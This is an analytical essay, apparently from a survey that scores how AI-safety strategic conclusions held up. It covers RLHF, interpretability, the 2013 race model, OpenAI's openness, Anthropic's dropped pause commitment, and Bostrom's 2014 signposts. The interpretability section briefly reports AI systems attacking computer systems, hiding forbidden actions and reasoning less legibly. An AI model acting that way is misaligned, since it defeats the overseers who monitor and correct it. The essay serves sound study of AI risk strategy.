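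Christiano also thought the commercial effect was small. He argued that OpenAI could have trained ChatGPT to imitate good conversations with much the same result, and that a team led by John Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist at OpenAI, would have developed RLHF or something equally good anyway. His "wild" guess was that all his work at OpenAI sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3 percent of four years is a little over four days.

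A critic replied that ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft and had advanced AI development as much as about $10 billion of investment would have, mostly because of RLHF. Christiano answered that people had underestimated language models and would soon have realized it anyway. He added that if similar sums were also credited to Microsoft's decision to invest, Google's early caution and every other supposed turning point, the total would far exceed the whole variation in AI investment.

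Ngo offers evidence that RLHF mattered more than Christiano admits. In its work on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI reported that its raters preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF to a 175-billion-parameter model trained without it. Another researcher told Ngo that the small model may have fitted the tastes of those particular raters, but the other model was more than 100 times larger. Hassabis said of Sparrow, DeepMind's early chatbot, that "you needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which according to Ngo did not use RLHF, became notorious for unhinged replies.

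The claim that someone else would have done it anyway is harder to assess. Irving led the work on Sparrow, former OpenAI employees did similar work at Anthropic, and Schulman had co-written a well-known paper on AI safety. Ngo points out that the likely substitutes also justified their work as safety research. Chatbots might have come noticeably later if all of them had held back, but any one of them holding back alone would have changed little.

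Marks objected that Ngo had left out the benefits. He argued that researchers who skipped RLHF and went straight to a more elaborate method could not have told whether its success came from the new idea or just from using human ratings. He also gave alignment training part of the credit for current AI systems doing much less damage than they could. He would change his work if someone showed that such research had done more harm than good, but he thought Ngo hadn't made that comparison.

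Ngo agreed that he couldn't make it reliably. His main complaint was that people with careers at stake were relying on claims about what would have happened without them, which are easy to distort and nearly impossible to check. He also noted that Christiano, Irving and Leike had presented RLHF as the first step toward better supervision, and that the next step had essentially never come. Transformer quotes a kinder assessment from Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research. He said basic methods for supervising stronger systems had worked better than he expected, although researchers had put less effort into them than he'd hoped.

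The evidence supports Ngo on the commercial effect of RLHF. ChatGPT would probably have been a worse product without it, and OpenAI might have released it later. Whether the work was a mistake also depends on how much safer RLHF made later systems, which nobody has estimated well.

### Premises that failed and advice that survived

| Conclusion | What happened to its premise | Remaining reason to act on it | Outcome |
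|---|---|---|---|
| Develop a theory of agency before anything else | Developers made very capable AI without one | A theory may help to align neural networks | Weakened |
| Treat specifying human values as the central problem | LLMs can judge outcomes about as well as ordinary people | A system can know what people want and pursue something else | Disputed |
| Use only methods that would survive an abrupt takeoff | AI has improved in many steps so far | The passage beyond human level may still be fast | Weakened |
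| Speed up LLMs because they are safer than reinforcement learning | Developers combined the two | LLMs may still be safer than the alternatives | Disputed |

None of the four entries is a clear reversal, although every premise has failed at least in part. The LLM entry is disputed partly because Ngo reports the argument from memory and doesn't recall who first made it, so there is no dated text to test.

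Evidence sometimes changes people's advice. People also replaced the reasons for their work while continuing much of it, which can be sensible or can be a way to avoid admitting a mistake. One way to tell is to check whether they gave the surviving reason before the old premise failed. MIRI passes this test on values, because it had long warned that an AI could understand human values without caring about them. Ngo's argument for theory looks more like a new justification, which doesn't make it wrong but means it has no track record yet.

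### Lower estimates of risk

Some researchers acted on the good news. Transformer reported that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He thought models learn to understand human values from their training text. He also expected developers to have many chances to correct mistakes, because new models are expensive, improve slowly during training and don't leap far ahead of the old ones. This counts as a reversal under the coding rules because he gave up the work, and the trigger was new evidence.

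In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent. He assumed no further progress on alignment. His new estimate is a forecast, so it isn't a reversal, and even a 5 percent chance of extinction would still be a serious risk.

Leike, who now leads an alignment team at Anthropic, agreed that developers can improve their safeguards with each model. But he said they were still working "on easy mode" because the models weren't really superhuman. Greenblatt and Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, also expected the hardest problems to come when AI systems are smarter than the people supervising them. Experience with weaker systems can't show how well the safety methods will work at that point. Stuart Russell, a professor of computer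 science at Berkeley, thought that safe AI was possible but that companies wouldn't achieve it without regulation, because they would have to make their systems millions of times safer to meet the standard for nuclear reactors.

These objections don't show that Dalrymple's estimate is too low, because nobody has observed a superhuman system failing either, but they do count against stopping the work. Greenblatt thought the risk from misaligned AI depended greatly on how hard people tried to reduce it, and could fall to 7 percent if governments cooperated and invested heavily in safety. If so, a low estimate may assume efforts that people would give up if they believed it.

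### From full explanation to useful tools

Interpretability research tries to find out what happens inside a neural network. For years, Anthropic's team aimed to explain networks completely by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts work together. Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December 2026 that the team had shifted toward work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A full explanation had proved difficult, while translating a model's internal activity into text was going better. Anthropic already used such translation tools to monitor its models, although the team didn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

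Part of the reason was that the great advantage of LLMs, their readable reasoning, was weakening. Lindsey noted that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its thoughts, and OpenAI had found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AI systems had also attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and investigators needed to know why.

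Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, called it a pivot from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving problems that matter directly for making AGI go well. The goal of full explanation should count as reversed for DeepMind. "Weakened" fits Anthropic better, because its team has changed its emphasis but still studies the basic science of how models think.

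Both decisions could turn out to be premature. One reason for pessimism was that single neurons often seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers concluded that networks pack unrelated ideas together, and that they would have to untangle those ideas before they could understand a network. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Cammarata, argues that the field misread this evidence. In the last layer of an early image model, almost no neurons made sense, but after ordinary improvements to the design, with no change in size or training data, 99 to 100 percent of them were easy to interpret. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, presents the argument as a working hypothesis and reports understanding most neurons in much larger models too. But knowing what each neuron responds to is only part of explaining why a model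 acted as it did, and teams that need answers about present systems can't wait for a full explanation.

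## How to act in a race between developers

Many researchers who study present AI systems work for the companies that build them. Most are there because of an older strategic conclusion that, since somebody will build advanced AI anyway, people who worry about it should found, fund or join a leading developer. Founders have acted on this conclusion at least three times, and each later company disrupted the plan of the one before.

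### Three companies, one argument

DeepMind's founders began in 2010 with hardly any rivals. One of them, Shane Legg, told an interviewer in 2011 that AI was his number one risk for the century. Another, Demis Hassabis, has described imagining that researchers approaching AGI would stop improving their systems and examine them in minute detail before going further. A developer can do that without being overtaken only if it is far ahead.

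OpenAI was founded in response to DeepMind. In May 2015, the year after Google bought DeepMind, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not stop itself from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. Open Philanthropy made a similar bet in 2017, when it gave OpenAI $30 million and its head at the time, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. But once OpenAI was a serious competitor, DeepMind could no longer count on a lead long enough to let it proceed cautiously.

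OpenAI's founders saw the danger of a race. In their 2018 charter they promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to AGI first, they would stop competing with it and help it instead. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. The promise was weak because OpenAI's leaders would have to decide whether the rival was safety-conscious, and they had started the company because they didn't trust the obvious candidate.

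Anthropic's founders then came to distrust OpenAI. Former employees told Nolan (*Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, 2026) that the seven founders left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly and weren't trustworthy enough to control such a powerful technology. Some also mentioned personal conflicts between Altman and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that a careful company can start a "Race to the Top" by showing that responsible practices are possible and making rivals want to copy them. This plan does not depend on finishing first. For example, when people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few such conversations those companies become much more interested in the practice.

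### The 2013 race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman) was published in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. It models how competition could make every developer less careful. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of c − s wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

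A team can therefore make up for lower ability by cutting safety, and a high µ means that ability matters more than cutting safety. The model also includes enmity, e, which measures how much teams mind a rival winning. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. The cost is ε/n, because the extra danger matters only if the team wins, which happens one time in n. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the cost, so they end up at

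s = µ / (e × n),

or at full safety if µ is at least e × n.

When µ = 2 and e = 1, a team that lowers its safety from 1 to 0.9 raises its chance of winning by five percentage points, a gain of 0.05. With two teams, the loss is 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.05, so cutting safety brings no benefit and both stay fully safe. With five teams, the gain is the same but the loss is only 0.1 × 1/5 = 0.02, so every team cuts. They stop at s = 0.4, where another cut of 0.1 would gain only 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02, the same as the loss. The chance of disaster is now 60 percent, and each team still wins one time in five.

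The same settings give these chances of disaster when teams know more:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that discovers it is weak has a reason to gamble. If everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but its lead limits how careful it can be. Its safety, meaning its chance of avoiding disaster, equals its lead over the runner-up divided by e, the level of enmity between teams, up to a maximum of 1. With e = 1, a lead of 0.3 means a 70 percent chance of disaster. Companies now publish test results with most new models, so the present race is probably closer to this case than to one where capabilities are secret.

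Adding teams can sometimes lower the risk. If teams know only their own capability, e is 0.5 and µ is 6, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from about 2 percent to 0.5 percent. This happens because only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

Armstrong and colleagues thought that encouraging teams to merge would usually be the most useful step. Founders of AI companies have mostly started new teams instead. But the model assumes that every team has the same motives, so it can't show what happens when an unusually careful team joins the race.

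Whether a more careful developer should enter a race depends on how its rivals respond. For example, two developers might each have a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster if they win, while a newcomer has a 15 percent chance of causing one if it wins. The newcomer has a one-in-three chance of winning. If its rivals carry on as before, the overall risk falls from 30 percent to 1/3 × 15 + 2/3 × 30 = 25 percent. If the extra competition makes them hurry and their risk rises to 40 percent, the overall risk rises to about 32 percent, which is worse than if the newcomer had stayed out. If they copy the newcomer's precautions and their risk falls to 25 percent, the overall risk falls to about 22 percent.

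### Openness

OpenAI's founders proposed another way to prevent a single developer from dominating, which was to give many people powerful AI so that nobody could use it to rule the rest. In their December 2015 announcement, they wrote that AI should be as broadly and evenly distributed as possible. They said they would encourage researchers to publish their papers and code, and would share any patents with the world.

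Within a week, Scott Alexander argued in *Should AI Be Open?* that if making AI safe is harder than making it powerful, publishing everything helps the least careful people most. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, discussed this objection in an email to Musk and the other founders. He wrote that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that it was fine not to share the science. He thought openness was the right policy for the time being because it helped with recruitment. OpenAI published the email in 2024, during its legal dispute with Musk.

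OpenAI's public retreat from openness took longer. It began when OpenAI warned in its charter that it expected to publish less, and then released GPT-2 in stages. In its March 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI left out the model's size, design and training data, giving both competition and safety as reasons. Sutskever told The Verge that month that the company's original approach of sharing its research openly had been wrong.

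This is a reversal. Changed incentives probably contributed, because by 2023 OpenAI was selling access to its models and its competitors could have used the details it left out. The safety argument could have been worked out when OpenAI was founded. It was in print within days, and Sutskever accepted it within a month. Anyone coding this case from public statements alone would date the change of mind years too late.

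OpenAI later moved partway back toward openness. In January 2025 Altman said the company had been on the wrong side of history about open models, and in August it released two that anyone could download. They were not its best models, so they don't restore the original conclusion. The original worry about concentrated power also remains, because closed development leaves control of the most capable systems with a few companies.

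### Staying behind the frontier

Singh (2026) reports in *Anthropic* that the company's founders had a working version of their chatbot, Claude, in 2022 but kept it from the public because they feared starting an AI race. OpenAI started one that November by releasing ChatGPT. In March 2023, Anthropic wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. It was now releasing Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

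A year later Anthropic launched Claude 3 Opus and said it beat rival models on most common tests. By 2026 Amodei described a lead of several months. In his November essay he acknowledged "a real tension", because a leading company has more power to pull others towards better practices, but being ahead also accelerates the field.

By the time ChatGPT was out, a race had already begun, and keeping Claude private could not prevent it. That doesn't show that Anthropic had to go from catching up to leading. Training the best models is very expensive, and the money comes from investors and from customers who prefer the best models. The founders could have predicted this pressure to lead in 2021.

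Anthropic's founders also had a reason for wanting to work at the frontier that predated the company. Ngo's *What just happened?* describes how Amodei pushed OpenAI to build GPT-2 and then GPT-3, and led the effort to train GPT-3 on 10,000 graphics processors. In 2019 Amodei told the journalist Karen Hao that he wanted a language model strong enough for a meaningful conversation about human values. If safety research needs the most capable models, a safety company that stays behind will do worse research.

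This entry should be marked "disputed", though the evidence leans towards a reversal. Anthropic had published that it did not want to speed up progress, which is weaker than promising never to have the best model. Some outsiders recall firmer private assurances, but many employees dispute that anyone gave them.

### Pausing alone

Anthropic's promise to pause was much clearer. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 set out AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards for more capable models. If Anthropic's models improved faster than its safeguards, it would stop training more powerful ones until the safeguards caught up. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a document for the British government, Anthropic said it was "unilaterally adopting" these protocols and called the commitment to pause perhaps their most notable aspect.

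In February 2026 Anthropic dropped that commitment. The new version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic no longer promises to follow the industry-wide recommendations if other developers don't. It argued that if one developer paused while the others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research.

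Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change in its announcement:

- Tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold.
- American politics had turned against regulation.
- One company could not provide some of the safeguards that the most capable models would need.

Anthropic cited a RAND report for the claim that stopping the most capable state hackers from stealing a model is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies.

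The newest of these reasons was that it proved hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic turned on stronger protections against biological and chemical weapons because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. Nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. The original plan assumed that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but a company that paused on such unclear evidence might persuade neither.

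Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the revision, was more critical of the original design. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he wrote that unilateral commitments to pause had never been a good idea, and that the poor prospects for regulation were not a recent discovery. He thought some companies close behind the leaders would treat another company's pause as an opportunity.

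Karnofsky also described how the promise affected judgement inside Anthropic. Its leaders thought models might well cross the next thresholds within two years. Declaring that a model had crossed one would have forced the company to stop or slow down, at great cost, so staff felt enormous pressure to conclude that it hadn't. He didn't think they had made any unreasonable calls, but he expected the pressure to grow. This is a serious objection to the old policy, and also to letting a company judge its own models. The new policy only partly addresses the second objection, by bringing in outside reviewers.

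The decisive argument was already available to Anthropic in 2023. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems and helped develop the idea of responsible scaling policies, discussed the possibility that they would hold back cautious developers while reckless ones rushed ahead. It suggested an escape clause for that situation, but a company using it would have to tell the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's policy always included language allowing it to revise key commitments if competitors didn't adopt similar ones. The foreseeability grade is therefore "stated in print".

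Anthropic had said in the first version that the policy would evolve, so some people would call the revision a legitimate use of that flexibility. But Anthropic had also advertised the pause as a commitment, and Karnofsky accepted that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some now considered all such promises by AI companies worthless. The recommended action changed from pausing unilaterally to pausing only when certain conditions about competitors hold, so the outcome is "reversed".

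Those conditions are narrow. Anthropic will delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety and Anthropic can't yet match them. The first condition fits the 2013 model well, because a developer can use a lead to work on safety only while it has one.

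Anthropic acted more cautiously than its change of policy might suggest. In *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei says the company had its first Mythos models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger protections against cyberattacks. Only a few partners working on cyber defence could use them before then. He thought the delay had probably lost Anthropic much of a lead of several months. The delay began in the same month that Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, and the promise had not required it. However, Anthropic delayed a release, while the old policy also covered training.

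| Conclusion | Outcome | Main trigger | Decisive argument available at the start? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness spreads power safely | Reversed | New argument and changed incentives | Derivable; in print within a week |
| A safety company should not advance the frontier | Disputed | Changed circumstances and incentives | Derivable |
| A developer should pause alone if safeguards lag | Reversed | New evidence and changed incentives | Stated in print |

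### The policy plans of 2023

Anthropic had hoped that governments would take over part of the work as the dangers became clearer. This was a reasonable hope in 2023. Safety advocates were often the first experts to explain AI to senior politicians, who knew they needed help. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, met several of these advocates, set up the AI Safety Institute and hosted an international summit at Bletchley Park. In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests.

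President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025. The next month Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. Soon afterwards Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, argued in *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This* that the methods of 2023 would not work again.

Politicians now believed they understood AI, so they had less use for a neutral briefing. They also knew which side the experts were on, because anyone could look up who had supported SB 1047, a California safety bill that had divided the industry. Republicans associated AI safety with Biden's regulations, which Democrats did little to defend. Polls found support for safety rules, but few voters ranked the subject among their priorities. Leicht warned that renaming the same agenda "AI security" would fool nobody.

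He also advised safety advocates against using up their political influence on state laws, which he thought would have little effect on the leading companies and would make enemies. Later events count against this advice. California and New York passed laws that require developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and the European Union adopted similar rules. By 2026 Anthropic listed these laws among the successes of its approach. But these laws mainly require transparency. Karnofsky didn't think legislators had come close to requiring ambitious safeguards or a pause, and found that they much preferred to require what companies already did.

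The federal government showed more interest in 2026. In September, the White House and leading AI companies agreed on voluntary commitments, and Amodei welcomed the government's support for independent evaluators who work inside AI companies. But in October, a leaked draft of a safety bill from Anthropic caused a backlash. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that the bill was not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law.

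Changed circumstances undid the plans of 2023, but people could have prepared for this change, since a president can revoke a predecessor's executive order and everyone knew there would be an election in 2024. The broader conclusion that governments should regulate advanced AI has survived. For the field as a whole, the advice to win over officials through neutral expert briefings is "weakened", because it may still work in countries where AI is less partisan.

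### Whether Anthropic's presence helps

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety and others published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI first while warning that it could escape human control, of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, and of weakening its pledges. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*.

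The statement's signatories don't share a strategy. Nate Soares of MIRI wants a halt, while Guillaume Verdon became known for campaigning to speed AI up. Geoffrey Irving also signed, although Ngo recalls that Irving supported scaling up language models while at OpenAI. The statement therefore shows how many people distrust Anthropic, but not how many have changed their minds about joining a leading developer.

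One of its charges is that Anthropic "quietly weakened" its pledges. This does not fairly describe the February revision, which Anthropic announced and explained at length, but it fits an earlier change better. In May 2025, the month Anthropic first had to meet its security standard for more dangerous models, it narrowed the standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. The company recorded the change in the policy's public changelog, where few people were likely to see it.

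Former employees have made a more specific criticism. Jacob Coxon, who resigned in September 2026, wrote that Anthropic's staff understand the risks but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe nobody else will act responsibly (extracts in Fortune, 2026). Shaya Zarkesh, who had led a research infrastructure team, argued similarly in an open letter that December. Zarkesh thinks this belief has accelerated the race and made it harder for companies to cooperate (Faisal, 2026, *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance*).

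Amodei explicitly rejects that description of the strategy. But he also admits that leading works better than following, which gives Anthropic's staff a reason to want the lead whatever they think of their rivals. In the 2013 model, a company that is sure only it can be trusted has high enmity, because it sees a rival's success as close to a disaster, and high enmity makes every team less safe even if the belief behind it is sincere.

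The best evidence for Anthropic's approach is that other developers have copied its safety measures. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within a few months of Anthropic's 2023 policy, and some companies built similar filters against biological weapons. Anthropic can't take all the credit for the frameworks, because the British government was asking developers for such policies at the same time. Copying can also lower standards. Anthropic's 2026 policy, like OpenAI's revised Preparedness Framework, makes its strictest promises depend on what competitors do.

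*Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) calls the strategy deeply flawed but accepts that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices and gained political influence through its commercial success. Mowshowitz thinks a company can be the best available and still not good enough. Both views are compatible with the simple calculation about a careful newcomer, in which better safety practices at other companies lower the total risk and a faster race raises it. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to say which is larger.

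Safety-minded people have continued to join Anthropic. Joe Carlsmith moved there in November 2025 to help design Claude's character, after almost seven years studying AI risk at Open Philanthropy, as he explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. Zarkesh joined in 2024 and left after losing confidence that Anthropic's existence made the world better off. Entries for individuals will therefore differ on this conclusion, and the entry for the field should be "disputed".

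The argument for leading is weakest if the lead is short. CA23 expects Anthropic to have less than a month to spend on safety research when its models approach the limit of what it can control. There is some support for this: Anthropic said in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, could nearly match Mythos at exploiting security flaws. If the lead is that short, Anthropic's remaining promise to delay while ahead would give it less than a month, unless its competitors or their governments agreed to slow down too.

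## Scoring conclusions from lists written down in advance

MIRI's shift to advocating a halt and Anthropic's dropped promise to pause are easy to find because people argued about them. People rarely write long essays to say that they still want alignment research to succeed. Suppose a field drew 100 conclusions and later reversed ten. If people wrote about every reversal but about only one in ten of the conclusions that held, a reader would find ten conclusions that were reversed and nine that held, and would estimate the reversal rate at 53 percent instead of 10 percent.

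Scoring a list written before anyone knew the outcomes reduces the bias that comes from counting only famous cases. The coder has to score every item, including the dull ones, so the reversal rate has a known denominator. Some bias remains because somebody chose what to put on the list.

### Bostrom's twelve signposts

In his 2014 talk on crucial considerations, Bostrom showed a slide of twelve things that people might want more or less of, which he called "very" tentative signposts. He explained their purpose by analogy with chess. A chess program can't calculate to the end of the game, so it looks some moves ahead and scores the position by rough features such as material and king safety. Bostrom's point was that people trying to reduce existential risk can't work out all the consequences of their plans either, so they need similar features to judge them by.

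A useful signpost has to be easy to recognise, and people have to be confident about whether more of it is good or bad. Raising "expected value" is good, but it is hard to see whether any particular action does so. The number of people in a lecture room is easy to count, but nobody knows whether a fuller room is better for the world. Bostrom was looking for a compromise between the two requirements, so his signposts are probably less likely to be reversed than the average strategic conclusion. He set aside the question of how much anyone could change them.

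Ten of the twelve had a sign. Economic growth had only a question mark, and Bostrom illustrated the difficulty with a secretary in Oxford's computer science department who sets up a mailing list. The mailing list saves everyone time at almost no cost, but it could make the world worse because its main effect might be to make AI arrive slightly sooner. Economists have since published models supporting either sign. In the notes to his 2026 paper, Bostrom cites work by Jones in which restraining growth can be best, and work by Aschenbrenner in which faster growth can improve long-run survival by shortening a dangerous period.

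Preventing small and medium-sized catastrophes also had a question mark. Bostrom said in the talk that it "looks good", but then called its sign very difficult to know, because a small disaster might lead people to build better safeguards against a large one. An item without a sign can't be reversed, so both are excluded from the denominator, which is ten.

Except for "In doubt", the codes in the table describe Bostrom's own position. "Held" requires a later text in which he still relies on the conclusion. "Not reversed" means only that he is not known to have changed his mind. "In doubt" means that later objections have made the sign hard to defend with confidence, whatever Bostrom now thinks.

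| Item | 2014 sign | His confidence | Strongest later challenge | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer hardware | Less | Best guess, with no knockdown argument | Part of the case depends on wanting slower AI, which is now disputed | Not reversed |
| Whole brain emulation | Less (?) | Very uncertain; his colleagues disagreed | Language models advanced first, so emulation matters less | Not reversed |
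| Human cognitive enhancement | More | Best guess | It may speed up dangerous research, or come too late | Not reversed; in doubt |
| AI progress | Less | Probably a little slower | His 2026 case for speed | Disputed |
| Leader's margin | More | Best guess; many years ideally | Trying to gain a lead can intensify the race | Held |
| Solutions to the control problem (roughly, alignment) | More | No stated doubt | Some of the work made commercial AI more useful | Held |
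| Effective altruism | More | "Robustly good" | Its supporters helped to start the companies now racing | Not reversed; in doubt |
| Peace and cooperation | More | Looks good | A tightly enforced AI treaty could become permanent or oppressive | Held |
| Synthetic biology | Less (?) | Looks bad, but he had thought about it less | None stronger than his own point that it might help cognitive enhancement | Not reversed |
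| Nanotechnology | Less | Looks bad | It has advanced much more slowly than people feared in 2000 | Not reversed |
| Economic growth | ? | Very difficult to tell | Models point both ways | No sign |
| Prevention of smaller catastrophes | ? | Looks good, but difficult to know | Small disasters might lead to better safeguards | No sign |

The three "held" entries rest on the 2026 paper. In its models, progress on safety makes waiting worthwhile. Bostrom also thought the United States and China might agree to suspend large training runs for a limited time if neither was ahead. He found it relatively attractive for one developer to use up its lead by pausing, because this needs no new enforcement agency and ends when a competitor catches up.

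The entry for the leader's margin is the least secure of the three. In 2014 Bostrom wanted a lead of many years, but by 2026 he put the actual leads at a few months. A lead is also worth little if someone can steal it. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026), Christiano argued that companies should pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise, he argued, China could steal a superintelligence during an intelligence explosion, and the companies could no longer slow down even if they saw their models going wrong. His argument makes a secure lead more valuable, so the entry keeps its sign.

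### The three hardest codings

On AI progress, the case for a reversal is that Bostrom wanted AI a little later in 2014 and published a paper in 2026 that mostly favours speed. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, counts the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. The paper's simplest model shows why it favours speed. If people now alive have 40 years left on average, and a successful superintelligence would give them 1,400, launching it at once raises their life expectancy whenever

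(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

where x is the chance that it kills everyone. The inequality holds for any x below about 97 percent.

The 2014 signs were about reducing existential risk, which is a different aim from the model's, so the model can't reverse the earlier conclusion. But the paper also contains warnings that apply whatever the aim. Pausing too early may make people less willing to pause later. If a pause exempts national security, the work may move to the military, and enforcing the pause could push governments toward totalitarianism. These are reasons to avoid some ways of slowing AI down, but they don't settle whether slower would be better. Bostrom did not say which timing he would favour all things considered, so "disputed" is the right code.

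Reports that somebody has changed their mind also need checking against that person's own words. *Bostrom Goes Unheard* examines an earlier claim that Bostrom regretted focusing on AI risk. Someone had posted the claim with a transcript of his interview with the online magazine UnHerd. According to the post, he now worried that fear would lead people to crush AI, but he could worry about that and still believe AI is dangerous.

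Even if Bostrom did reverse his view, others moved the opposite way. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, recommends in *AI 2040: Plan A* that the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040, ten years later than it would arrive in the same scenario without their intervention. In September 2026 Amodei called on the leading companies to improve their models more slowly. According to Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*, Altman and Musk quickly backed the call, Hassabis backed it more cautiously, and the White House objected.

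Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible using evidence and careful reasoning. Bostrom endorsed it more warmly than almost anything else on the slide. Its supporters went on to fund much of AI safety research, but they also helped the leading AI companies. Open Philanthropy, for example, gave a grant to OpenAI. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports interviews with 17 experts about the field's strategy and mistakes. Five thought the existence of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic was probably bad. One of them, Daniel Filan, said that if people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong." Adam Gleave thought the AI safety community's record had quite possibly harmed the world.

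These criticisms are about AI safety, which only partly overlaps with effective altruism. Another interviewee, Jamie Bernardi, thought OpenAI might have done good overall, because ChatGPT made policymakers pay attention. It is also unclear which companies would exist today if the movement had never started. The overall effect could still be good, but "robustly good" was too confident.

Human cognitive enhancement still has supporters, despite the objection that it could also speed up dangerous research. A reply in *What is AI safety's line of retreat?* treats making people smarter as the obvious strategy if alignment proves too hard. Timing is now a bigger problem than it was in 2014. A child conceived in 2027 would be about twelve when the delay in *Plan A* ends, too young to contribute. On that schedule, selecting embryos would have almost no effect on the outcome. Whether enhancement would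 help or hurt matters only to people who expect AI to take much longer, or who have a way to enhance adults.

Bostrom reversed none of his ten signs on a strict tally, which counts only clear reversals, and three on a generous tally, which also counts signs that are disputed or in doubt. Including the prevention of smaller catastrophes, based on his spoken remark, would raise both denominators to eleven. The ten signs are not independent. Bostrom wanted slower hardware partly because it would delay AI, so a change in the sign for AI would also remove much of the case for slower hardware. His separate reason was that scarce computing power forces the builders of AI to understand what they are doing.

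### The plan of 2024

*Have we already lost?* (2026), a series of posts from that April, describes the plan its author was following in mid-2024 and reviews how it went. The author had helped to write the original proposal for responsible scaling policies. The plan had three steps:

1. Buy time, preferably through companies' promises to stop if their models became too dangerous. A less popular option was for a careful developer to win the race by enough to have months to spare.
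2. Build AI systems that could double or triple the productivity of research, and find ways to align or control them. These methods did not have to work on a superintelligence.
3. Use the work of those systems to solve the technical and political problems that a superintelligence would raise.

To carry it out, people would invest heavily in Anthropic, move talented staff into evaluations (tests of what models can do), develop safety methods on current systems, and prepare more ambitious research for AI to take over later.

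This plan is a weaker test than Bostrom's slide because the author wrote down this version two years afterwards, when some of the results were known. A commenter also thought it was the plan of one group, associated with the Berkeley research centre Constellation, while others in the field were working to keep other plans viable. But the author thought people had largely carried out the plan, which makes it harder to blame its failures on a lack of effort.

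The score depends on whether a step failed in execution or the conclusion behind it was mistaken. A step fails in execution if the reasons for it remain good but people don't carry it out or outside events stop them. A conclusion is mistaken if the step would not have achieved its aim even if people had carried it out. The setbacks that followed the American election of November 2024 count as failures of execution. The new administration opposed or revoked many of the policies the author had counted as progress, but this did not show that they were bad policies.

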